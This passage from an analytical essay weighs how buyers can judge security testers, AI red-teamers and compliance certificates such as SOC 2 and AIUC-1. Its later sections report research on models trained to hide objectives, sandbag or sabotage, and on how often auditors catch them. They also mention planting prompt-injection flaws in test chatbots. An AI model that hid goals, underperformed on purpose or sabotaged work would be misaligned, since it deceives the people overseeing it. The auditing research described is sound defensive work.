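Some clients use the scores to decide who may submit reports. Node.js, a widely used open-source project, requires a Signal of at least 1.0 on HackerOne. This threshold is fairly low, since a researcher with no spam reports scores exactly 1.0 with equal numbers of valid and not-applicable reports, regardless of how many informative ones they have. Node.js lets researchers without a score send a limited number of reports, which eases the cold-start problem. Researchers below the threshold have to contact the security team through a chat channel.

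Casey Ellis, who founded the rival platform Bugcrowd, accepts such limits as a way to buy time but thinks they are wrong in the long run. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Ellis argues that a vulnerability is a risk no matter who finds it, so turning away researchers with low scores leaves some risks unreported. Ellis would rather improve triage, and cites Microsoft figures that show how hard this is. Submissions there rose tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist. At 24%, these checks take at least 2,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 15 engineers.

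AI can do some of this checking. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested language models, including GPT-5, on reports from a set of 9,942 that HackerOne had made public. The models did well on valid reports but often accepted invalid ones. Newer models may well do better.

Even so, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). Sprague expects routine flaws to earn less as automated tools find more of them, and thinks people have an advantage in finding flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. If so, Signal will become a weaker sign of personal skill, because anyone with a good tool can file valid reports. Impact should hold up better as long as the most valuable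 flaws still take human judgement to find.

### Bounties and competitions for AI flaws

AI companies run their own bounties. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists programmes from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's covers some attacks specific to AI, and Bugcrowd administers the OpenAI programme, which is for security flaws. Anthropic's programme for model safety runs on HackerOne and is open only to researchers it invites. Earlier experiments with bounties for bias included one in 2021 for Twitter's image-cropping algorithm.

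HackerOne (2025) reported that prompt injection vulnerabilities on its platform rose 540% in a year. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programmes covering AI systems doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%. These percentages don't show how many researchers have a long record in AI. HackerOne's formulas don't separate AI flaws from others, so its scores have the same pooling problem as Fiverr's, although a client can ask the researcher which reports concerned AI.

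Competitions can supply a more specific record. At the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, participants in Generative Red Team 2 were challenged to find flaws in OLMo, an openly available language model. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), their reports had to address whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the model's documentation.

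The last question deals with a problem that is less severe in ordinary software, where it is obvious, for example, that a stranger should not be able to read customers' files. People disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss drug doses or write a cruel joke, so a judge needs a written statement of what the model is supposed to do. But the developer writes that statement, and can limit what counts as a violation by promising very little.

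### Confirming a flaw that comes and goes

A language model can give a different answer each time someone enters the same prompt. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a researcher reports an attack that works 5% of the time. An analyst who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and might close an honest report as not applicable, in which case the researcher loses five points. With 20 attempts, the analyst has a 64% chance of reproducing the flaw, and with 60 attempts about 95%. Whether the researcher gains seven points or loses five may therefore depend on how many times the analyst tries the attack.

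A flaw can be harmful even if attacks on it rarely succeed. An attacker who can try 300 times will probably succeed with an attack that works only 1% of the time. For a chatbot that issues refunds, one success may be enough. The success rate matters more when the concern is ordinary users getting bad advice by accident, since most of them will ask only once.

Accepting any single failure as a finding would be too lenient. If a model breaks its rules at random once in 10,000 answers, a researcher who collects 30,000 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one example. A screenshot of it would show that the model gave a bad answer, but it would be poor evidence of a flaw that anyone could exploit. A bounty programme for AI would do better to announce beforehand how many attempts its analysts will make and what success rate counts as a confirmed finding. It should also keep the tested version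 of the model available, because an update could make a real flaw disappear before analysts check the report.

Even when everyone agrees on what a system does, they can disagree about how much it matters. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that examines open-source code, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities. It rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026) tells in *curl on OSS-Scanner* what the maintainers decided:

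| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report described the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. But 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something that needed attention. The scanner was right about whether the problem was a vulnerability in 11% of the reports.

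Part of that gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and now treats more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so the same 45 reports might have scored better a year earlier. Maintainers of ordinary software have at least judged hundreds of earlier cases. Companies that run AI bounties have far fewer precedents, so two of them could easily rate the same finding's severity quite differently. Automating the decision wouldn't remove the problem, since *Narratives Mislead* (2026) documents how language models misjudge severity in bounty reports.

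### What the score leaves out

A strong record on HackerOne is good evidence that a researcher can find real flaws, and it is much harder to earn through politeness than a five-star average is. But it doesn't show how many flaws the researcher missed or how much of any system they examined.

Suppose one researcher spends an hour on each of 100 systems, looking for a single common flaw, and finds it in 20. Another spends 100 hours on one system and finds four of its five serious flaws. If all the bounties are at the same level, the first researcher earns five times as many points, while both have a Signal of 7 and the same Impact. A company that hires the higher scorer to test its chatbot may get an expert check for one flaw and little attention to any others.

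Under a bounty, a researcher who spends a week carefully examining a payment system and finds nothing isn't paid, so researchers have good reason to move on when a target looks well defended. Enough researchers with different interests may together cover most of a system. But a client who receives no reports for three months can't tell whether the system is sound or whether researchers have been looking elsewhere.

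A clean result from a tester with an excellent record can also be wrong. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg posted that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more problems in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days, the security company Aisle filed 29 reports using its own AI system, and curl accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes these events. Fort works for Aisle, which sells code audits, but Stenberg had announced the empty results before Aisle reported anything, and curl's maintainers judged the findings.

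According to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026), Aisle had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl by mid-October, more than any other group or person. That would be an outstanding record on a bounty platform. Three weeks later, Anthropic's scanner sent the 45 reports that included five more confirmed vulnerabilities. Some may have come from newer code, but Aisle had probably missed others. To measure what share of the flaws a tester finds, a buyer needs a system whose flaws are already known.

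## Testing the testers on systems with planted flaws

Customers of medical, food and forensic laboratories can rarely tell whether a result is right. Laboratories deal with this partly through proficiency tests, in which an examiner sends them samples whose contents the examiner already knows and checks their answers. Security testers can take the same kind of test on a system with planted flaws.

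### Spiked livers and mock networks

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam for 14 veterinary laboratories. The examiners added lead to healthy cow liver and sent it out with a story about dying calves and an image of damaged brain tissue. The laboratories had to decide what to test for, which made the exam harder than most chemistry exams, where participants know the substance in advance and can prepare their instruments. Thirteen laboratories diagnosed lead poisoning. The other ruled it out because the subcontractor that did its chemical analysis reported a lead level that was far too low.

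These exams can expose a weak minority. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* reviews a scheme with about 150 participating laboratories, a minority of which made most of the errors. ISO/IEC 17043 (2023) sets requirements for examiners' competence and impartiality. Impartiality would matter in AI security because the people best able to plant flaws often work for the testers' competitors.

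The payment card industry already tests security firms this way. Its rules require evidence that an approved scanning vendor has checked a business's internet-facing systems and passed them, according to the *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) from PCI SSC, the industry's standards council. To win approval, a vendor scans a mock customer network in which the council has planted vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. According to PCI SSC's *Become an ASV*, a council representative also plays the client in a phone call to see whether the vendor can work out what to scan. Vendors pay for the test and retake it every year. If a vendor fails three times, the council may make it wait before another test or refuse to test it again.

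A scanning vendor can run much the same software on the mock network as on a client's, so a pass is decent evidence of how well its later scans will work. A red teamer's results depend more on who does the work and how many hours they spend.

### Seven freelancers with excellent reviews

*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes a cheap version of this exam. A blogger built a login page with two serious flaws, either of which let an attacker in, and paid seven freelance testers from an online marketplace between $20 and $400 to examine it. All seven had overwhelmingly positive reviews.

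Five testers found neither flaw. The $40 tester noticed one but misdiagnosed it, and the $400 tester found the other. A tester with more than 100 positive reviews charged $100 and took every technical detail in their report from automated tools. Another ran a malicious script that the blogger had left as bait. One tester accepted $35 for work that they said usually cost $200, because cancelling the order would have hurt their profile. The marketplace's reputation system may therefore have encouraged a rushed job.

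Even two planted flaws can provide strong evidence that a tester is very weak. If detections are independent, a tester who finds 80% of flaws would miss both 4% of the time, while one who finds 20% would miss both 64% of the time, or 16 times as often.

The blogger didn't hire any badly reviewed testers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse. One of the flaws was also an artificial puzzle, a password hidden in a deliberately garbled database query. Still, the experiment shows that testers with excellent reviews can easily do poor work.

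### Four teams and a hidden objective

In the best-known test of this kind in AI, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The objective was to exploit quirks in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing these quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

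Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and could search its training data. All three found the objective by examining the model's internal workings, attacking it with prompts and searching the data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

Limited access is the obvious explanation. Only one team worked that way, so it may just have been less skilled or less lucky, but a later experiment also suggests that access mattered. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the game, and tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

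This matters to buyers because many outside red teamers get little more access than the fourth team had. A tester who did well in an exam with full access might do much worse on a job that offers only a chat window.

### Innocent models and false alarms

The four teams examined a single model that had a hidden objective, so they risked little by being suspicious. A good exam should also include systems with nothing wrong, because a tester who reports everything will find every planted flaw.

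*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that included such models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during testing. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging, partly because the first team had given those three distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the second team got two right, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

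An easier test had a much better result. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it, and added two benign models. Anthropic's automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher used its reports and transcripts to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the auditor lost that evidence by averaging over thousands of conversations. Buyers of automated red teaming should therefore ask who will read the individual attacks.

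### From single games to benchmarks

One game isn't enough to estimate how often an auditor succeeds. People can't replay a game once they know the answer. Taylor and colleagues considered the ten models in their practice and final games too few to estimate detection rates. AI auditors can repeat a test from scratch, so researchers have started building larger sets of models to test them on.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constantly flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. Using ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI model write many varied passages for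 the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining the models' internals helped on some models but did worse than the best prompting tools.

The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviours from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the same behaviours from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An auditor who advertises a 51% detection rate may therefore be no better than one who advertises 22% if they took different tests.

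Real hidden behaviours might be harder to find than planted ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in 61 small models using seven training methods. Mixing the behaviour into a model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to detect from the model's internals.

But planting a flaw can also damage a model in ways that make the exam too hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined two published sets of models and found that some had lost much of their ability to chat or reason normally. One common method of reading a model's internals worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. So an auditor's score on planted behaviours could be higher or lower than their success rate on real ones. The score is more useful for comparing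 two auditors who took the same exam than for predicting how many real problems either will find.

Ordinary security flaws are probably easier to plant realistically. A developer can put back flaws that earlier tests found, such as a debugging mode left switched on or a refund tool that accepts another customer's order number.

### How many flaws make a fair exam?

Suppose a buyer wants to tell a tester who finds 80% of serious flaws from one who finds 50%. The buyer plants *n* flaws and sets a pass mark of *c*. If a tester finds each flaw independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

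$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table shows how often exams of different lengths would give the wrong result.

| Planted flaws | Pass mark | 80% tester fails | 50% tester passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 17% |
| 19 | 13 | 7% | 8% |
| 28 | 19 | 4% | 4% |

The buyer needs at least 19 flaws to keep both errors below 10%, and at least 28 to keep both below 5%. Screening out very weak testers takes far fewer. With five flaws and a pass mark of three, a tester who finds 80% of flaws on average fails about 6% of the time, and one who finds 20% passes equally often.

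A buyer choosing between testers can compare how many planted flaws they find without setting a pass mark. A tester who finds 80% of flaws is 1.6 times as likely to find a given flaw as one who finds 50%, and only 0.4 times as likely to miss it. Finding eight out of ten therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9, which raises the chance that the tester is the better one from 50% to 87%. Finding six out of ten lowers that chance from 50% to 30%.

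These figures assume that the flaws are independent. If all ten are versions of the same prompt injection, a tester who knows the trick may find all ten and one who doesn't may find none. Survey statisticians use a simple correction for this. When flaws come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between finding one flaw and finding another in the same group, the number of independent flaws that would be equally informative is

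$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

An exam with 20 flaws in four groups of five, and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, is only as informative as one with about seven independent flaws. Planting one flaw in each of ten parts of the system is therefore better than planting ten in the chat window.

### A paid trial on a prepared system

An ordinary company can't train 56 models, but it can make a copy of its own chatbot with invented customer records and plant five to ten flaws. The copy might include a document with hidden instructions that the chatbot obeys, a memory that carries one user's details into another's session, and a safety rule that the chatbot breaks only after a long conversation. The company then pays two or three testers to examine the copy, with the same access and about the same hours as they would have on the real job. It counts how many planted flaws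 each tester finds and how many nonexistent problems each one reports. New testers could also show their results to later clients in place of ratings.

One Contra seller charges $2,500 for a four-day assessment. At that price, trying three testers would cost $7,500 and take up the developers' time. Such a trial makes little sense before a $2,500 job, but is easier to justify before a $100,000 contract or for a system that can move money.

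Testers may work harder than usual when they know they are being tested. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988) describes a pilot study in which 50 laboratories received some samples openly and others disguised as ordinary work. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the disguised samples. *Blind testing in firearms* raises the same concern about open proficiency tests in forensic science. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory tries to avoid this problem by having its own staff slip mock cases into the normal workload.

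A company could do something similar by stating in the contract that some of the year's tests will contain planted flaws, without saying which. It would put the flaws in a test copy of the real system, so that the tester looks for planted and real ones at the same time. The share of planted flaws found then gives a rough estimate of how many real ones exist:

$$\text{estimated real flaws} = \frac{\text{real flaws found}}{\text{share of planted flaws found}}$$

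If the tester finds six of eight planted flaws and nine real ones, the estimated total of real flaws is 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12, which suggests that about three remain. Planted flaws also make clean reports more useful, because a tester who finds seven of the eight planted flaws and no real ones has at least shown that they looked carefully. The estimate will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, which seems likely when the company's own developers plant them.

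### OWASP's questions for vendors

Buyers can narrow the field before paying for any trials. The guide to choosing AI red-teaming vendors that OWASP published in February 2026 lists green and red flags for this purpose. Help Net Security gives several examples:

| Green flags | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Attacks over several messages, with results the client can reproduce | Stock jailbreak prompts presented as original work |
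| Custom tests that produce new findings | Vague claims of one-click testing or complete coverage |
| A person verifies the most serious findings | Tests of the model's answers that ignore its tools and actions |
| Reports that explain the effect on the business | |

The guide also tells buyers to distrust scores when the vendor won't explain how it calculates severity. Serious vendors should be able to replay an attack from their logs, and say how long they keep a client's data and whether they share it with outside AI providers.

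In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"*, the German testing firm usd (2026) considers the guide solid but argues that it emphasises automated tools too much and neglects the websites and other software around the model. The firm sells testing by human experts, so it has an interest in the first criticism. The SRLabs case supports the second criticism, because the testers got in without attacking the model.

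Most of these criteria concern a tester's method, and a good method doesn't guarantee good results. Red flags are still a sound reason to reject a vendor, because someone who never tests the refund tool can't find a flaw in it. Green flags are weaker evidence, since an LLM can write a proposal that promises all of them. Suppose 90% of good testers and 60% of weak ones appear to meet every criterion. Meeting them all then multiplies the odds that a tester is good by only 1.5, while falling short divides those odds by four.

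Even a novel finding from an earlier job, though evidence of results, doesn't show how much the tester missed. So buyers should also ask how many flaws the tester found when last tested on a system with planted flaws, how many were planted, and who planted them. Few AI red teamers are likely to have an answer yet, but the question would give them a reason to take such a test.

### Keeping the exam secret, and paying for it

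Tests with planted flaws lose value as their answers become known. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the model from the 2025 game, which helps researchers but also lets any auditor practise on it. Similarly, Anthropic used the same game to develop its AI agents and to measure their performance, and warned that the results might be unrepresentative despite its precautions. Freelancers could also pass answers to one another, so a company that reuses its prepared chatbot for a year may end up measuring which freelancers have already heard about the flaws.

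Somebody therefore has to keep planting new flaws, and new kinds of AI systems will need new exams anyway. Suppose it costs $40,000 a year to build and grade an exam with 20 new, realistic flaws. No company would spend that to choose a tester for a $20,000 job. If 40 testers split the cost, each pays $1,000, but then the examiner's customers all want to pass. An examiner competing for their fees might make the exam easier, much as garages have reason to pass cars in emissions inspections.

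A freelance platform could use its commissions to pay for an exam on systems with planted flaws, with new flaws each year, and show each tester's score and its date beside the star rating. But a platform earns more when more of its testers look good, so it would be better for an outside examiner to plant the flaws and mark the results.

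## Certificates paid for by the seller: SOC 2, Delve and AIUC-1

A freelance platform that examines its own testers has a reason to pass them. Security certificates raise a similar problem, because the company seeking one usually chooses and pays the issuer. In the US, the best-known document of this kind is the SOC 2 report, which software companies show to business customers. Companies that make AI agents can now also get AIUC-1, a certificate that its creator links to insurance.

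### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report describes the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data and gives an accountant's opinion on them. A control might be a monthly review of which employees can open customer files. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

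Under state law, only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a SOC 2 report. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, publishes the standards. Its vice-president Amy Pawlicki stressed in the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the report is not a certification. An examination can cover one to five subjects (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), so two companies with the same badge may have had quite different checks.

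A SOC 2 report also has little to do with how an AI model behaves. The maker of a support chatbot could restrict its employees' access, keep perfect logs and earn an excellent report, even if cleverly worded requests get the chatbot to pay refunds. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new criteria that mention prompt manipulation, data poisoning and model monitoring (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If approved, they would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027.

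Dozens of software companies sell tools that collect the evidence for a SOC 2 examination. Most can't sign the report, so some refer clients to accounting firms. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned that some of these companies promised results within weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, of the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from certain firms would be identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, but the article appeared weeks before the Delve scandal made the same complaint widely known.

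The AICPA's ethics code is meant to keep the accountant independent of the tool vendor. According to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, the accountant must set the examination fee. Independence may be compromised if the vendor sells the examination as part of a package and sets the fee, if the vendor dictates the deadline, or if the accountant relies heavily on one vendor for clients. Advertising a "100% pass rate" may also break the code. But the code doesn't bind software vendors, and an accountant who objects can lose a large source of work.

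### Who checks the accountants

Accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which an independent accountant examines the firm's work every three years. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), the reviewer studies the firm's system of quality control, interviews staff and reads the working papers from a sample of jobs. The sample must include SOC 2 work. The firm then gets a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. The firm usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest that the firm has with its own SOC 2 clients.

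Marc Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software and recommends auditors to its customers. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, looked up 261 firms that perform SOC 2 examinations:

| Peer review record | Firms |
|---|---|
| Published a pass | 193 |
| Published a pass with deficiencies | 7 |
| Published a fail | 4 |
| Kept the result confidential | 31 |
| Last review over three years old | 17 |
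| No completed review | 9 |

Of the 204 firms in the first three rows, 95% had passed. A pass is about as common as a five-star rating on a freelance platform and probably not much more informative. If 98% of good firms and 85% of weak ones pass, a pass raises the odds that a firm is good by only about 15%, while any lesser result cuts those odds to about a seventh. Firms with bad results also have more reason to keep them confidential, so a buyer should ask the 31 firms that haven't disclosed a result for theirs.

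The AICPA says that a peer review pass gives no assurance about any single job. If a firm skips the testing on one SOC 2 examination in ten, a reviewer has a 10% chance of picking a bad file when reading one and a 41% chance when reading five. Reading several files works much better against a firm that copies nearly everything, because comparing any two of its reports may be enough to raise suspicion.

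In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may pick about five examinations led by different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

Customers can't easily make this comparison. A company shares its SOC 2 report only with selected readers, so a customer will often see just one report from a given auditor, and templated text looks normal until someone sees it in a second report. In Delve's case, a leak let people compare hundreds of reports.

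### What DeepDelver alleged and Delve denied

Delve, founded in 2023, sold software that it promised would get companies through SOC 2 and similar checks in days. In December 2025, a spreadsheet with links to its clients' confidential audit reports became public. The following March, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of people from client companies, published its analysis of the leak in *Delve* (2026). The group accused the company of inventing evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denied this. The table draws on DeepDelver's post and on IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), which reported both sides.

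| Allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|
| 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports shared nearly identical text, including grammatical errors | The similarities come from standard templates |
| Delve drafted auditors' conclusions before clients had supplied their evidence | Delve does not issue reports, and independent auditors are responsible for the opinions |
| Delve gave clients ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | The materials were templates |
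| Two audit firms handled over 99% of recent clients and approved reports without real testing | Customers can choose their auditor, and the firms in Delve's network are widely used |

Delve says the similarities came from templates, as Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* also reported. It therefore seems to accept that they exist, and the dispute is over what they mean. All 259 Type II reports contained the same auditor's conclusion, with the same word missing from one sentence. This is strong evidence that someone copied the text, but weaker evidence that nobody tested the controls. Accountants normally follow model wording for their opinions, and an auditor who carelessly copied the text may still have tested the controls carefully.

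The timing would be more damaging, because an auditor's conclusion can't rest on evidence the client has not yet supplied. The auditors' working papers should show who tested what and when, and state boards of accountancy could ask to see them. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, pointed out that the allegations were still unproven in May 2026.

Delve faced some consequences while the allegations were still unproven. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave because trust had broken down, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Several well-known customers announced moves to competitors. A class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*.

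The AICPA responded with measures for SOC 2 work in general and made no finding about Delve. Besides the advice to reviewers, its staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of SOC 2 firms from June 1, 2026. It also has specialists recheck the work of some peer reviewers. Pawlicki said that accountants who sign reports without doing the work should expect peer reviewers to find deficiencies, and that those who sign without being licensed or enrolled are breaking state law.

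### Why the customers believed it

Before the scandal, a prospective customer would have found many reassuring signs about Delve. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* named several prominent investors and reported more than 500 customers. Delve's news page displayed coverage from TechCrunch and Business Insider, including of the company's $300 million valuation. According to DeepDelver, Delve's staff kept mentioning customers such as Lovable, a fast-growing AI company, on sales calls. DeepDelver had doubts but concluded that if Delve was good enough for Lovable, "they had to be doing something right".

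Hundreds of customers are good evidence of a provider's quality only if many of them checked for themselves. Suppose a well-known company has a 70% chance of choosing a provider if it is good and a 40% chance if it is bad, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. Three such customers who judged independently would give a ratio of about 5.4. If the second and third copied the first, the ratio would still be 1.75, however many others did the same. Investors may have been copying customers too, since rapid sales growth is one thing they look for.

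Most customers also wanted the certificate more than the examination. They needed it to close sales, and a quick report with no awkward findings was enough for that. They could have been entirely satisfied with a provider who checked nothing, just as the clients in the earlier example gave better ratings after clean reports.

Delve's low price should have been a warning. According to DeepDelver, Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then eventually dropped the price to $6,000 and added a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver reports that the customer got only a vulnerability scan instead of the penetration test.

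Delve also gave each client a trust page, a public web page listing the client's security measures. DeepDelver's author says their company's page showed a full set of measures, including a penetration test, before the company had done any work. *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* cites the group's claim that 321 of 322 such pages listed the same SOC 2 controls. If this is right, the pages couldn't help a buyer tell companies apart.

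### When certified sites are worse than the rest

Certificates can be worse than useless if untrustworthy sellers are the keenest to get them. Benjamin Edelman tested this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), using privacy seals from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer at the time. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal in a list of about half a million popular websites, and judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, which visited sites automatically, downloaded their programs to look for spyware, and entered new email addresses to see whether spam arrived.

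In SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore about 18 to 1 with the seal and 39 to 1 without it, which gives the seal a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who understood these figures would have trusted a site slightly less for displaying the seal.

Sites with seals may have had more ways to fail, since a site that doesn't ask for an email address can't send spam to it. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the certified ones still did significantly worse. An earlier version of the paper found that certificates from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were a mildly good sign.

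The explanation lies in who applies. A site will want a seal if

$$g > f + c$$

where *g* is the extra profit from displaying it, *f* is the fee and *c* is the cost of passing the check. A famous retailer gains almost nothing, because customers already trust it, so it may not apply. Suppose a small honest shop would gain $5,000, while a site that sells its visitors' addresses to spammers would gain $20,000. The fee is $1,000. If the certifier only reads the site's privacy policy, passing might cost either of them another $1,000, and the spammer has the most to gain. If the certifier instead signs up with test addresses and watches for spam, the spammer has to give up that business. When it is worth $30,000, the spammer stays away, and the honest shop still applies.

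So a certificate is most useful when passing costs a bad seller much more than a good one. Raising the fee doesn't achieve this, and in the example it would drive out the honest shop first. Certifiers also have to keep checking sellers after certifying them. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recertification more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

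In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Tom Van Goethem and colleagues studied security seals, rather than privacy seals, from ten companies that scan websites for vulnerabilities. With the owners' permission, they spent up to eight hours attacking each of nine certified sites and found serious flaws in seven. They also built an online shop with known vulnerabilities and had eight of the companies scan it, a test similar to the planted-flaw exams for red teamers. The best of the eight found fewer than half of the flaws.

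The seals also created a new risk, because some disappear from a site if its owner doesn't fix a flaw in time. An attacker can monitor thousands of certified sites without probing them, then concentrate on those whose seals have just disappeared.

Nobody has published a comparison like Edelman's for SOC 2, and Delve's customers were not necessarily less secure than other companies. But the same mechanism could easily apply to them, because a company with poor security has more to gain from an auditor who won't look closely than a company that can pass a demanding examination. If buyers accept both auditors' reports equally, the careful auditor costs more and offers the company no obvious advantage.

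### AIUC-1 and its tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or changing records. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against it, says that a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed the standard. The company seeking the certificate still pays for the audit, but the auditor has to test the agent as well as read documents. The accounting firm Sensiba says that ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, differs because it does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

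The tests resemble ordinary red teaming. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its aIQ Capture platform had undergone more than 900 technical tests in areas including prompt injection, invented answers, harmful content and high-risk subjects. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for auditors, passed an audit by Schellman in May. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, other certificate holders include Intercom, the voice company ElevenLabs and the automation company UiPath, whose assessment covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios.

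Testers must repeat the technical tests at least every three months. This is an advantage over an annual report because a buyer who looks at a certificate on a random day will see test results that are about six weeks old on average, instead of six months. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so it can add new attacks as researchers discover them. Retesting with only the old attacks would mainly show that the developer had fixed those.

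The public announcements give buyers much less information than the tests could. They name the agent, the auditor and sometimes the number and kinds of tests. A count such as 900 tests measures effort, as does a freelancer's offer of 500 automated probes. Buyers need to know how many attacks succeeded and how serious the results were.

An agent with a perfect score may still be vulnerable. Suppose 100 of the 900 tests were prompt injections and the agent resisted all of them. The tester can be 95% confident only that such attacks succeed less than about 3% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A vendor could also get an agent certified while it has few permissions and later connect it to a customer's payment system, where the same success rate would be far more dangerous. A buyer should therefore ask for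 the full test report and check which version of the agent was tested and which tools it could use.

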